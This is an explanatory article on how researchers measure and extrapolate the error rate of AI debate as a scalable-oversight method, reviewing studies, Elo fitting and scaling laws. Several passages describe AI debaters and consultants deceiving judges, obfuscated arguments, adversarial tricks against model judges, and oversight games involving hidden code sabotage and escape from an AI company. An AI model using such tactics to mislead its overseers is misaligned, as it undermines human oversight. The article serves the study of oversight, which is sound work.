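# Extrapolating AI debate error from easier questions and smaller capability gaps

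## What does it mean to extrapolate the error of AI debate?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor could not answer or check alone. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one defends an answer and the other attacks it, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides who is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI. The systems debate each other many times and earn reward for winning, so if honest answers usually win, training should make the systems more honest.

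Whether debate works depends on how often the judge reaches the wrong answer. Researchers can measure this debate error rate only on questions whose answers they already know, which tend to be easier, and so far they have mostly used debaters not much more capable than the judge. Developers want to use debate for hard questions and with debaters far more capable than any judge. Extrapolating debate error means using the existing measurements to estimate the error rate under those harder conditions.

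The number matters because safety arguments would rely on it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company will not sabotage the work. The argument requires that the agent make mistakes in at most some small fraction ε of cases, and that the company can tolerate that many. The tasks in question would take a person 5 to 15 days.

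### How a debate runs

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can see nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears a single line of argument rather than every consideration about Alaska and Bali, but both debaters had reason to choose their best arguments.

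The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, but they show how it can work in an idealised one. Suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number, and her total is false. When she splits the total into counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, at least one count must also be false, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. A 300-digit range takes about a thousand halvings, and the judge does nothing harder than addition and that one test.

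If every debate went like this, the error would be zero no matter how hard the question was. But in the proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half is false. Real debaters have limited computing power and real judges make mistakes, so real debates have an error rate that someone has to measure.

### What researchers compare debate with

To interpret an error rate of 16%, one needs to know how often the judge would have erred without debate. One comparison is consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of ordinary training on human feedback, where a model may learn to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is. Their debaters and consultants were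 people, many from New York University's debate team, who argued over science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges erred in 16% of debates and 26% of consultancies. When the language model GPT-4 argued instead, judges erred in 22% of debates and 20% of consultancies, rates too close to tell apart.

The other comparison is with the judge working alone. In the story experiments, this baseline is close to a coin flip because the plots are invented and general knowledge doesn't help. Before the arguments began, judges put their confidence between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The baseline is much stronger when the judge can see everything the debaters see, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found little or no advantage for debate over it in that setting.

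Hiding the story creates an information asymmetry, a convenient gap to study because the experimenter can impose it on any judge and remove it by handing over the text. A debater can close part of this gap by quoting a sentence, since the judge knows the quotation is genuine. When the debater is ahead because it reasons better, there may be no sentence to quote. Kenton and colleagues make this case for studying differences in skill directly, and Buhl and colleagues observed in 2025 that the gains seen with hidden texts had not carried over to setups without them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) have since found some gains without hiding anything from the judge, with debate beating consultancy for three of five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Still, projecting from hidden-story results to superhuman debaters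 changes the kind of gap as well as its size.

### Ground truth, and where it runs out

To count a verdict as wrong, a researcher needs ground truth, an answer known to be right independently of the debate. Elasky and colleagues therefore chose code and puzzles, whose answers can be checked against test cases or a hidden solution grid. They only hypothesize that their findings carry over to subjects where no program can check the answer. Debate would be most useful in those subjects, because a supervisor who has a reliable answer key hardly needs a debate.

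Researchers get around this partly through "sandwiching", an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). They pick a task where a model is already better than one group of people but worse than another. The weaker group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without expert help, and the experts then judge whether the group succeeded. Cotra's example was health advice from GPT-3, which had been trained on far more medical text than a layperson ever reads, much of it wrong.

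In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe the design as two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts work with the model until they are satisfied. In the outer loop, the experts grade the result, and the researchers revise the method and start again. They hope to find a method that succeeds in the inner loop at the first attempt, so that it can still work when no experts are left to grade it. For their own trial, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design and used existing answer keys instead of experts, as Kenton and colleagues later did. People who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. But the setup was fragile. In each task, the researchers had to drop one of the five participants because that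 person did better unaided than the model. On the exam questions, that person scored 84%, against 57% for the rest.

By late 2026, the problem was instead that there was very little gap left between the best models and the experts who are supposed to grade them, at least on research calculations in theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

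Answer keys for hard questions are also less reliable than they look. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine six well-known sets of physics questions. In the three sets drawn from public sources, they looked at 152 cases in which a model had apparently failed every attempt, and found that the question, the key or the grading software was at fault in 148. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test that experts wrote to be very difficult, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the auditors removed the flawed questions and corrected the grading.

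Faulty keys distort a debate error rate in a way that is easy to work out. Take questions with two options, and suppose the judge errs on 5% of them while the key is wrong on 10%, independently. The study will record an error whenever exactly one of the two is wrong:

0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.14

That is nearly three times the true rate. If answer keys get worse as questions get harder, the recorded error will rise with difficulty even when the judge is just as accurate. The recorded error can also be too low, because a judge who makes the same mistake as the key is marked correct.

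### Error as a function of difficulty and gap

Debate error, e(d, g), is the chance that the judge's verdict is wrong when the question has difficulty d and the capability gap between the debaters and the weaker judge is g. Difficulty might be the share of solvers who fail, the hours a skilled person would need, or the number of steps in the answer. The gap might be the difference in the share of problems each model solves alone. The widest gap that Elasky and colleagues tried was 50 percentage points, with a debater that solved 62.5% of the puzzles and a judge that solved 12.5%. One of their programming pairs had a gap of 8.5 points, with the debater at 73.7% and the judge at 65.2%.

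The error function e is different for each protocol, subject and kind of judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weakened judge that heard an extra rebuttal was nearly as accurate as a standard judge that did not. But Elasky and colleagues, whose models were not being trained on the verdicts, found that rebuttals made no measurable difference. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which the two AI systems work towards agreement step by step. For one pair of models, the cooperative format did better by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge and slightly worse with the two stronger ones. So the ranking of protocols can change with g, and we can't use one protocol's error curve to predict another's.

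If the judge is wrong in k of n debates, the estimate of e is k/n, with a standard error of √(e(1−e)/n). The standard error is about 3 percentage points for the 154 human debates that Michael and colleagues ran.

The measured region is the set of pairs (d, g) at which someone has run debates and scored them against ground truth. The target region is the set of pairs at which someone wants to rely on debate. Estimating the error at a gap of 30 points from results at 20 and 40 is interpolation. There are data on both sides, so the estimate would be badly wrong only if the curve behaved oddly between them. Estimating the error at 80 from the same results is extrapolation, because there are data on only one side.

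With two variables, researchers can extrapolate without noticing. They can easily widen the gap g by choosing a weaker judge, and they can raise the difficulty d while keeping the judge and debaters close in capability. A study might then cover a wide range of gaps on easy questions and a wide range of difficulties at small gaps, but include no hard questions with large gaps. The safety argument depends on the error rate in those missing cases, which are outside the measured region even though g and d are each within the range tested.

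Any such curve also needs a reference line at 50%. A judge who tosses a coin between two equally likely answers is wrong half the time, so an error of 45% means the judge has learned almost nothing from the debate. Above 50%, the judge would do better to toss the coin. A straight line through errors of 10%, 20% and 30% at gaps of 1, 2 and 3 reaches 60% at a gap of 6, which would mean that debaters were actively misleading the judge. That could happen, but the line is not evidence for it, because any rising straight line eventually passes 50%.

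The reference line changes when right and wrong answers are unbalanced. If a debater proposes its own solutions and 74% of them are right, a judge who approves every solution without checking it errs only 26% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore report macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge handles right and wrong solutions.

### The two assumptions

Every extrapolation of e(d, g) assumes that the curve fitted in the measured region keeps the same form outside it. The data rarely show whether it does. Suppose a study finds errors of 10%, 14% and 18% at gaps of 1, 2 and 3, each uncertain by 3 points. A straight line fits these errors and gives 30% at a gap of 6, but a curve that flattens out at 20% and one that bends upward to reach 50% fit about as well.

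Cotra openly relies on something like this assumption. She expects that techniques that let weaker people match experts "stand a good chance of just continuing to work" once models pass the best humans, provided the techniques have already worked in several subjects and for people at several levels of ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, relies on "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump far when computing power and research effort rise gradually. That is a reasonable basis for testing repeatedly as models improve, but it is a claim only about capabilities. A small gain in capability could still produce a large rise in error if it gave debaters a new way to win.

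The second assumption is therefore that debaters in the target region win by the same means as those in the measured region. Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of error in the roughly two dozen debates that their judges got wrong. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument. Better debaters should make the first kind of mistake less often, which would help the trend continue. But dishonest debaters improve too, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that there may be strong dishonest strategies their debaters never found.

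Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, described obfuscated arguments after running debates between people on physics problems. Both debaters know that such an argument contains a flaw, but neither can feasibly find it. The honest debater can say only that some step must be wrong, and a dishonest debater would say the same about a long, sound argument. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second assumption because they may start to help dishonest debaters win only when questions are harder or debaters are more capable, in which case few or none of the measured errors would come from them.

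## What did the 2024 studies find as debaters and judges got stronger?

Two studies from 2024 found that judges made fewer mistakes when better debaters argued before them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested twenty debaters on a single reading task. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested five debaters on nine tasks and found a weaker effect. Both sets of debaters are now old. Khan and colleagues ran their main experiments in December 2023 and January 2024, and their strongest model was GPT-4-Turbo. Kenton and colleagues' strongest was Gemini Pro 1.5, from early 2024. Predicting how often judges would err with more capable debaters therefore requires extrapolating beyond the data from both studies.

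### Twenty debaters and a hidden story

Khan and colleagues used the same collection of science-fiction stories as the earlier experiments with human debaters, and again hid the story from the judge. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. One debater defended the right answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting. The debaters argued for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. Software checked every quotation against the story and marked exact matches as verified. The researchers told the judge to trust only those.

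Khan and colleagues created debaters of many skill levels without any training. In best-of-N sampling, a debater writes N versions of its argument, and a second model, which like the judge can't see the story, picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. In critique-and-refinement, another model suggests improvements and the debater rewrites its argument. The researchers applied these methods in different amounts to make seven debaters from GPT-4-Turbo, seven from Claude 2.1 and five from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and added an unmodified Claude 1.3.

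The twenty debaters met in 40 pairings, arguing both sides of 291 questions, and their wins and losses gave each an Elo rating. Across the model judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling scored 141 and GPT-3.5 with the same sampling scored −60, a difference that gives the first debater about a 76% chance of beating the second. The ratings depend only on which debater the judge preferred, so they can be computed without an answer key, but a high rating need not reflect good arguments. Debaters allowed to write more got higher ratings because the judge favoured length, so the main experiments had a strict word limit.

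When GPT-4-Turbo judged debates between two copies of itself that used best-of-16 sampling, it erred in 24% of them, compared with 46% of consultancies and 52% of questions it answered with no help. When it could read the story, it erred on 7.5% of questions, so debate reduced its error by about 60% as much as reading the story did. Human judges erred less often, in 12% of debates, 22% of consultancies, and 40% of questions they answered without a transcript.

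### The advantage of arguing for the correct answer

To see why better debaters might help the judge, Khan and colleagues also rated each debater separately on defending correct answers and on defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when defending correct answers, and the gap between the two ratings grew with overall skill.

This difference determines the error when a model debates a copy of itself, since the two sides are otherwise equally skilled. If a debater is rated 100 Elo points higher when arguing for the correct answer, the judge will pick the wrong answer about 36% of the time. At 200 points, the error falls to about 24%. On a separate set of 400 questions, Khan and colleagues found that the judge's error in such debates fell as the debater's overall rating rose. The relation was roughly linear for each of three judges, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5.

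In consultancy, by contrast, judges made more mistakes as consultants became more persuasive, because this helped wrong consultants more than right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback start out good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so searching for more persuasive arguments improves the wrong side more. If so, truth has no general advantage in persuasion, and the debate result depends on having an opponent who can respond.

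A recent experiment with people is consistent with that reading. In Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants discussed questions about science, logic and probability with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer. Advisers did better arguing for the right answer than for a wrong one only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. When participants received no feedback, a consistently wrong adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%.

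### How solid is the slope?

The twenty points on the line are weaker evidence than twenty points from different models would be, because they came from only four language models and the choice of model predicted persuasiveness better than any sampling method did. GPT-4-Turbo was also no more persuasive when choosing from 32 arguments than from 16, so more sampling could not have extended the line much further.

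The line also depends on which model selects the arguments. In the main experiments, GPT-4-Turbo both selected the debaters' arguments and judged the debates. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Base to select the arguments instead, the judge's error rose and the link between skill and accuracy weakened. They point out that Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 also judged more accurately when debaters were stronger, although neither had selected any arguments. This is good evidence that the trend isn't specific to one judge, but weaker evidence of how steep it is. The results with human judges also raise doubts about the steepness. Khan and colleagues tested two lower-rated debaters with human judges, one based on Claude 2.1 (rated 79) and one based on GPT-3.5 (rated −60). Both led to more errors than GPT-4-Turbo did, but their results were very similar to each other, even though their ratings were further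 apart than those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo.

Another problem is that the models sometimes conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, possibly because they were trained to be honest. Each concession gives the judge the correct answer. If debaters always conceded in this way, the error would fall to zero, but a developer would learn nothing about how the judge handles a debater determined to deceive. The researchers reworked their prompts to reduce concessions, and chose the story task partly because long stories offer quotations for either side. Still, some of the advantage of arguing for the correct answer may come from the models' reluctance to deceive, which a deceptive model would lack. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would suit such models.

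The judges' mistakes give a more encouraging explanation for the trend. Khan and colleagues read every debate that a human judge got wrong, and in 67% of them the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often it never used a sentence from the story that would have settled the question. A better debater would have found more of those sentences. On this explanation, the trend depends on the task having such sentences to find. The GPT-4-Turbo judge did better when debaters could offer only quotations than when they could offer both quotations and arguments, and it did worse with arguments alone.

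### Results with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues had first tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. GPT-4 debated and judged questions from ten standard test sets, and on nine of them debate did worse than the best method in which GPT-4 answered alone. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They also had the weaker Claude 2 judge debates between GPT-4 debaters, which is closer to debate's intended use, but Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments. A judge can also ignore a debate about an exam question and rely on what it already knows, so the hidden-story results don't reliably show how much debate helps on such questions.

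These negative results appear in an appendix. On the forum LessWrong, a reader named Ryan objected that the abstract made the findings sound more general than they were. One of the researchers agreed that the task was narrow and described how the trend might break. If human debaters knew that a language model would judge them, they might try strange adversarial strategies, and the researcher would not have been surprised if these worked well enough to undo the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The researcher didn't consider this a serious problem for debate, because language models were far more vulnerable than people to such attacks. But it matters a great deal for extrapolating the trend, because picking the best of 16 ordinary arguments is unlikely to produce a strategy that takes deliberate effort to invent.

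### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held beyond stories. They took 128 questions from each of nine data sets, with two possible answers per question. In three of the tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five, covering school mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, debaters and judges saw the same text. The ninth used questions with images. Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, choosing the most persuasive of four arguments each time, and four models of different strength judged.

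Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of text task, which nobody had shown before without a hidden text. The comparison with a judge working alone was more mixed:

| Judge | Article hidden: debate compared with answering alone | Nothing hidden, text only: debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
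| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

The image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5's gain with nothing hidden had a p-value of 0.037, meaning that a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 27 if debate made no difference. This is weak evidence because the study made many such comparisons. When there was an article, every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best by simply reading it.

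The right-hand column shows why extrapolation is risky. Going up the rows, the judge gets weaker and the capability gap widens, but the benefit of debate does not steadily grow or shrink. Debate hurts when the judge and debaters are the same model, may help when the judge is somewhat weaker, and hurts again when the judge is very weak. Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and that Gemini Pro 1.5 could not benefit from debates between copies of itself. Elasky and colleagues later proposed a condition that would explain both results. They found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of summarising them. A critic that is the same model as the judge has no such advantage, and a very weak judge plausibly fails to check the claims.

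### When a debater picks its own answer

In most of these experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend. A deployed model would normally give the answer it thinks is right. To approximate this, Kenton and colleagues defined open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it would have given, and an opponent argues for the other answer. They reused the existing debates, sorting them by which debater had been assigned the answer that Gemini Pro 1.5 preferred. That answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of the image questions.

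In open consultancy, where a single consultant argues for the answer it prefers, judges were about as convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges were much better than in open consultancy at noticing when the protagonist was wrong, but somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

That trade can make the overall error rate misleading. Suppose the protagonist is right 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it errs on 16% of questions and never catches a mistake. Another judge accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones, so its error is

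0.84 × 0.15 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.19

The second judge looks worse but is far more useful as a supervisor. The error of the judge who always agrees will also fall as the model gets better at the questions, even though the judging hasn't improved. So falling error in open debate is good news about supervision only if the judge also catches a steady or growing share of the wrong answers.

### A weaker slope outside hidden texts

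For their own trend line, Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with and without best-of-4 sampling. They drew 512 pairings, split equally among the data sets, and had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge them. Each debater made only an opening argument.

As in the earlier result, all five debaters were more persuasive when they had the correct answer, but this time the advantage mostly did not grow with debater skill. It rose slightly on tasks where an article was hidden from the judge and showed no clear trend on text tasks with nothing hidden. The judge's error also fell with stronger debaters when there was an article to quote, but otherwise debaters differed little in rating or error. Kenton and colleagues suggest that when judges have no other access to the facts, they depend more on what debaters tell them.

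The judge's mistakes suggest a further reason. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 that were about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. A stronger debater can choose better quotations, but it can do much less to help a judge who fails to follow a correct objection.

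Best-of-4 sampling raised Gemini Pro 1.5's Elo rating, a measure of its persuasiveness, without significantly lowering the judge's error. Kenton and colleagues call this a mildly negative sign, because best-of-N sampling is meant to stand in for training debaters to win.

The flatter line should be interpreted cautiously. Opening arguments don't include rebuttals, which are supposed to make lying hard in debate, although cutting the main debates from three rounds to one had made no significant difference. The line covers only five debaters, and one of them, GPT-3.5, may be misplaced. The Gemini judges rated it lower than its general abilities would suggest, possibly because they preferred arguments from their own family of models. The two studies also scaled their ratings differently, so their slopes can't be compared directly. A 200-point lead means winning 76% of debates on Khan and colleagues'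 scale and about 72% on Kenton and colleagues'.

Results with newer models do not simply continue either trend. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater on ten little-known scientific and technological developments, and hid no information from the judges. Human judges' error fell from 58.7% before the debate to 42.4% after it, still far above the 12% that Khan and colleagues found with a much older debater. The questions and judges were different, and Carro and colleagues deliberately arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Changing the task can evidently affect error more than two years of progress in debaters does. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2's error fell from 15.2% to 9.6%, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from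 14.7% to 21.1%, an increase just short of statistical significance.

### Skilled people as stronger debaters

In 2023, people were the best available stand-in for highly capable AI debaters. The experiments by Michael and colleagues therefore provide a second comparison, between weak AI debaters and skilled human ones, both judged by people. Replacing GPT-4 with people lowered the judges' error in debate from 22% to 16% but raised it in consultancy. Khan and colleagues later found that error also fell in debate and rose in consultancy as debaters and consultants became more skilled.

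The difference in debate is only 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5 points given 87 AI debates and 154 human ones. Michael and colleagues did not find it statistically significant. They added the AI debaters partway through the project, so the two groups of debates differ in more than the debaters' skill.

GPT-4 was a poor debater for reasons that have little to do with deception. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters, and 35% of its quotations were repeats, compared with 3% of theirs. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who erred in only 13% of consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer, compared with 40% when a human consultant did so. Judges erred more often, in 26% of consultancies, when GPT-4 defended the right answer. The lower end of this trend therefore comes from a debater that could barely carry out the dishonest role.

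The upper end is uncertain too. If the dishonest human debaters missed a winning strategy, as Michael and colleagues allow, the low error is partly due to their mistakes, and reading the transcripts can't rule this out. A researcher can search the story for a decisive sentence that an honest debater overlooked, but to find a better lie, the researcher has to invent it, then guess whether the judge would believe it and whether the honest side could answer it. Error analysis will therefore tend to find ways for honest debaters to improve and miss ways for dishonest ones to do so, which makes forecasts based on it too optimistic. Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers will need to push debaters much harder to win, probably by training AI systems to do it.

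### Why a slope against debater strength is not a slope against the gap

Taken together, the 2024 results support the claim that error falls as debaters get stronger, over a short range of debater skill. The trend is clear mainly where debaters can quote a text that the judge hasn't seen. It doesn't show that error falls as the capability gap widens, because the gap also depends on the judge's ability, which affects error too.

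A wider gap between the debaters' skill and the judge's could come with lower or higher error, depending on which skill changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the error in percent is 30 − 2D − 5J, where D is the debaters' skill and J is the judge's, and the gap is D − J. If the debaters improve by one step and the judge stays the same, the gap widens by one and the error falls by 2 points. If the judge gets worse by one step and the debaters stay the same, the gap also widens by one, but the error rises by 5 points. If both improve by one step, the gap stays the same and the error falls by 7 points.

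The effects in this example go in the same direction as those in the data. Khan and colleagues found that judges made fewer errors when the debaters were stronger, and that weaker judges made more errors on the same transcripts. With the same debaters, human error fell from 12% to between 2% and 5% when the researchers combined several people's verdicts on each question, giving more weight to confident ones. Part of that gain may have come from the transcripts rather than better judging, since each judge had read a different debate on the question.

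A slope against debater strength is also a slope against the capability gap only when the judge stays fixed, and even then the debaters' ratings depend on which judge is used. With GPT-4-Turbo judging, the best-of-32 version of GPT-4-Turbo beat the best-of-8 version of GPT-3.5 in 82% of debates. When GPT-3.5 judged the same transcripts, GPT-4-Turbo won 70%. A weaker judge has more trouble telling good debaters from bad ones, so it rates the same two debaters closer together.

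Both studies also relied mainly on their strongest model as the judge for these trend lines. GPT-4-Turbo judged debaters built from itself and weaker models, as did Gemini Pro 1.5. Apart from any advantage from hidden texts or extra sampling, the debaters were never more capable than the judge. The trend lines therefore mostly show what happens as weaker debaters approach the judge's capability, while the safety question is about debaters who exceed it. The tests with weaker judges come closer to that situation. Khan and colleagues found that error also fell with stronger debaters when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 judged, and Kenton and colleagues saw broadly similar results with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge.

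If people are the final judges, their ability will stay roughly fixed while the debaters improve, so what matters is how human judges' error changes as debaters get stronger. Khan and colleagues tested this directly with three debaters, based on GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, and the judges' error was almost the same for the Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 debaters.

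## How is an error curve fitted across capability gaps?

The trend lines from 2024 mostly show how error changed as debaters improved in front of one judge. To forecast the error for an untested pairing, a researcher also needs to know how error changes with the judge. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) varied both sides by having about fifteen language models play each other in four games. In each game, one side oversees and the other tries to defeat the oversight. One game was debate, in the format Kenton and colleagues used. The others were Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden traitor), a contest to hide and detect sabotage in code, and a role-played escape from an AI company.

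In the debate game, the judge is the overseer. The two debaters together count as the other side, which wins whenever the judge picks the wrong answer. That side's win rate therefore measures how often a given judge errs when a given model debates, which is the quantity used to fit an error curve. Grouping the debaters this way is odd, because one of them is arguing for the truth.

### Turning verdicts into ratings

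The results fill a table with a row for each judge and a column for each debating model. Each cell holds the share of debates that the judge decided correctly, so one minus that share is the debate error rate. Engels and colleagues summarise the table with Elo ratings. Every model gets two of them, E_G for its record as a judge and E_H for its record as a debater, because a model may do well in one role and badly in the other. The chance that the judge is right is then

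p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A judge with the same rating as the debaters is right half the time, and one rated 400 points above them is right 91% of the time. The fitting procedure finds the ratings that make the observed verdicts most likely. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would not change these probabilities.

Writing e for the error rate 1 − p, the same formula becomes

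log₁₀(e/(1 − e)) = (E_H − E_G)/400

The fraction e/(1 − e) is the odds of an error, and its logarithm is the log-odds. Each 400-point increase in the debaters' lead over the judge multiplies the odds of an error by ten.

With fifteen models, the ratings replace 225 win rates with 30 numbers. These ratings are accurate only if one judge's advantage over another is the same against every debater. For example, the formula assumes that a judge that is 100 points better than another against weak debaters is also 100 points better against strong ones. A judge that is easily fooled by one model's style of argument would violate this assumption, and the weakness would not show in its rating, which averages over all debaters.

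### Linking the ratings to general ability

These ratings describe only the models that took part. To forecast results for other models, Engels and colleagues relate each rating to a measure of general ability, the model's Chatbot Arena rating. Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

They expect the relation to have three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a model can't play the game at all, so its task rating stays flat. Above g₁, the rating rises in a straight line. At a higher level g₂, the model plays as well as anyone can, and the rating is flat again. They call this curve a double ReLU, after a function common in neural networks. ReLU(x) equals x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and the curve is

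E(g) = E₁ + α[ReLU(g − g₁) − ReLU(g − g₂)]

where E₁ is the rating on the lower plateau and α is the number of task points gained for each point of general ability between g₁ and g₂.

Engels and colleagues first checked the shape on a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by stopping at 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs then played each other. Both plateaus appeared, because weak models often broke the rules and the strongest had found the winning strategy and could improve no further.

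In a real oversight game, the available models may cover only part of this curve. Engels and colleagues therefore compared four candidates: a straight line, a line with a lower plateau, a line with an upper plateau, and the full curve with both. They chose between them with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters in the curve and L is the likelihood of the data under its best fit. The curve with the lowest AIC is preferred, and an extra parameter lowers the AIC only if it raises ln L by more than 1. Suppose a straight line (two parameters) reaches ln L = −20.0 and a line with an upper plateau (three parameters) reaches −19.4. Their AICs are 44.0 and 44.8, so the straight line is preferred even though the plateau fits slightly better.

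This is a sensible way to avoid reading too much into noise, but it gives no evidence that the line continues beyond the data. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) shows the difficulty of extrapolating, using toy programs that accumulate mathematical rules. A curve that levels off fitted best in all five runs of at least 200 rounds. Shorter runs ended before growth slowed, so fitting the same curve to them could not give an estimate of where it would level off. AIC also favoured different curves for different short runs.

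### What happened in the debates

Engels and colleagues took 20 questions from each of four data sets that Kenton and colleagues had used. On TruthfulQA, the questions about common misconceptions, a judge's rating rose with its general ability, while the debaters' rating stayed roughly constant. The patterns were similar on QuALITY, the reading task with hidden stories, and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, although the puzzle results were noisier. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short articles, both ratings were mostly flat.

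They call the TruthfulQA result promising because a model that specialises in oversight might stay effective even against extremely persuasive debaters. The sabotage game had the opposite pattern, with a nearly flat line for the overseer and a steep one for the attacker, so greater general ability would favour the attacker.

The reliability of the debate result depends mainly on the flat line for debaters. With 20 questions, one question that every judge gets wrong adds 5 percentage points to every error rate in the table. The larger number of pairings doesn't reduce this effect, because they all use the same questions.

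### A flat line is also a forecast

A flat line for the debaters is still a strong prediction. The flat line means E_H is constant, and if the judge stays the same, E_G is constant too. The predicted error rate therefore stays the same however capable the debaters become.

Small departures from flatness would matter a great deal. Take a judge rated 200 points above the weakest debaters, so that it errs in 24% of debates. Now suppose the debaters become 800 points more capable in general:

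| Debater rating gained per point of general ability | Judge's error after an 800-point improvement |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | 11% |
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.2 | 44% |

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers' own online summary, lists models with ratings from 1103, for a small Llama model, to 1377, for a version of GPT-4o, a span of only 274 points. Over that range, a slope of 0.2 would raise the error from 24% to 30%. A study with 20 questions could easily miss that rise, but at a gap of 800 points the same slope would leave the judge doing little better than chance.

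The negative slope is also plausible, since Khan and colleagues found that error fell with stronger debaters. When Engels and colleagues later used their lines for forecasts, they replaced slightly negative slopes with zero because they thought such slopes were probably noise. This is cautious, but their forecasts therefore leave out the main benefit that the 2024 studies reported.

The line could also be flat for different reasons. Both debaters are the same model, so a more capable model improves both the honest and the dishonest side, and the two improvements may cancel out. That balance could shift if one side began to improve faster. Alternatively, none of the models may have been good enough at misleading a judge for general ability to make a difference. In that case, the data lie on the lower plateau of the double ReLU, and the debaters' rating will start to rise at some level of ability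 that no tested model had reached. Over the tested range, this curve is identical to a permanently flat line. The rise could come from debaters adopting a new strategy, such as the obfuscated arguments described earlier.

In the sabotage game, more capable models won more often because they produced working sabotage more often. Their working sabotage was no harder to detect than that of weaker models. A rating therefore may not show what a model is good at. Similarly, a debate rating measures only how often the judge erred, not how well the dishonest debater deceived.

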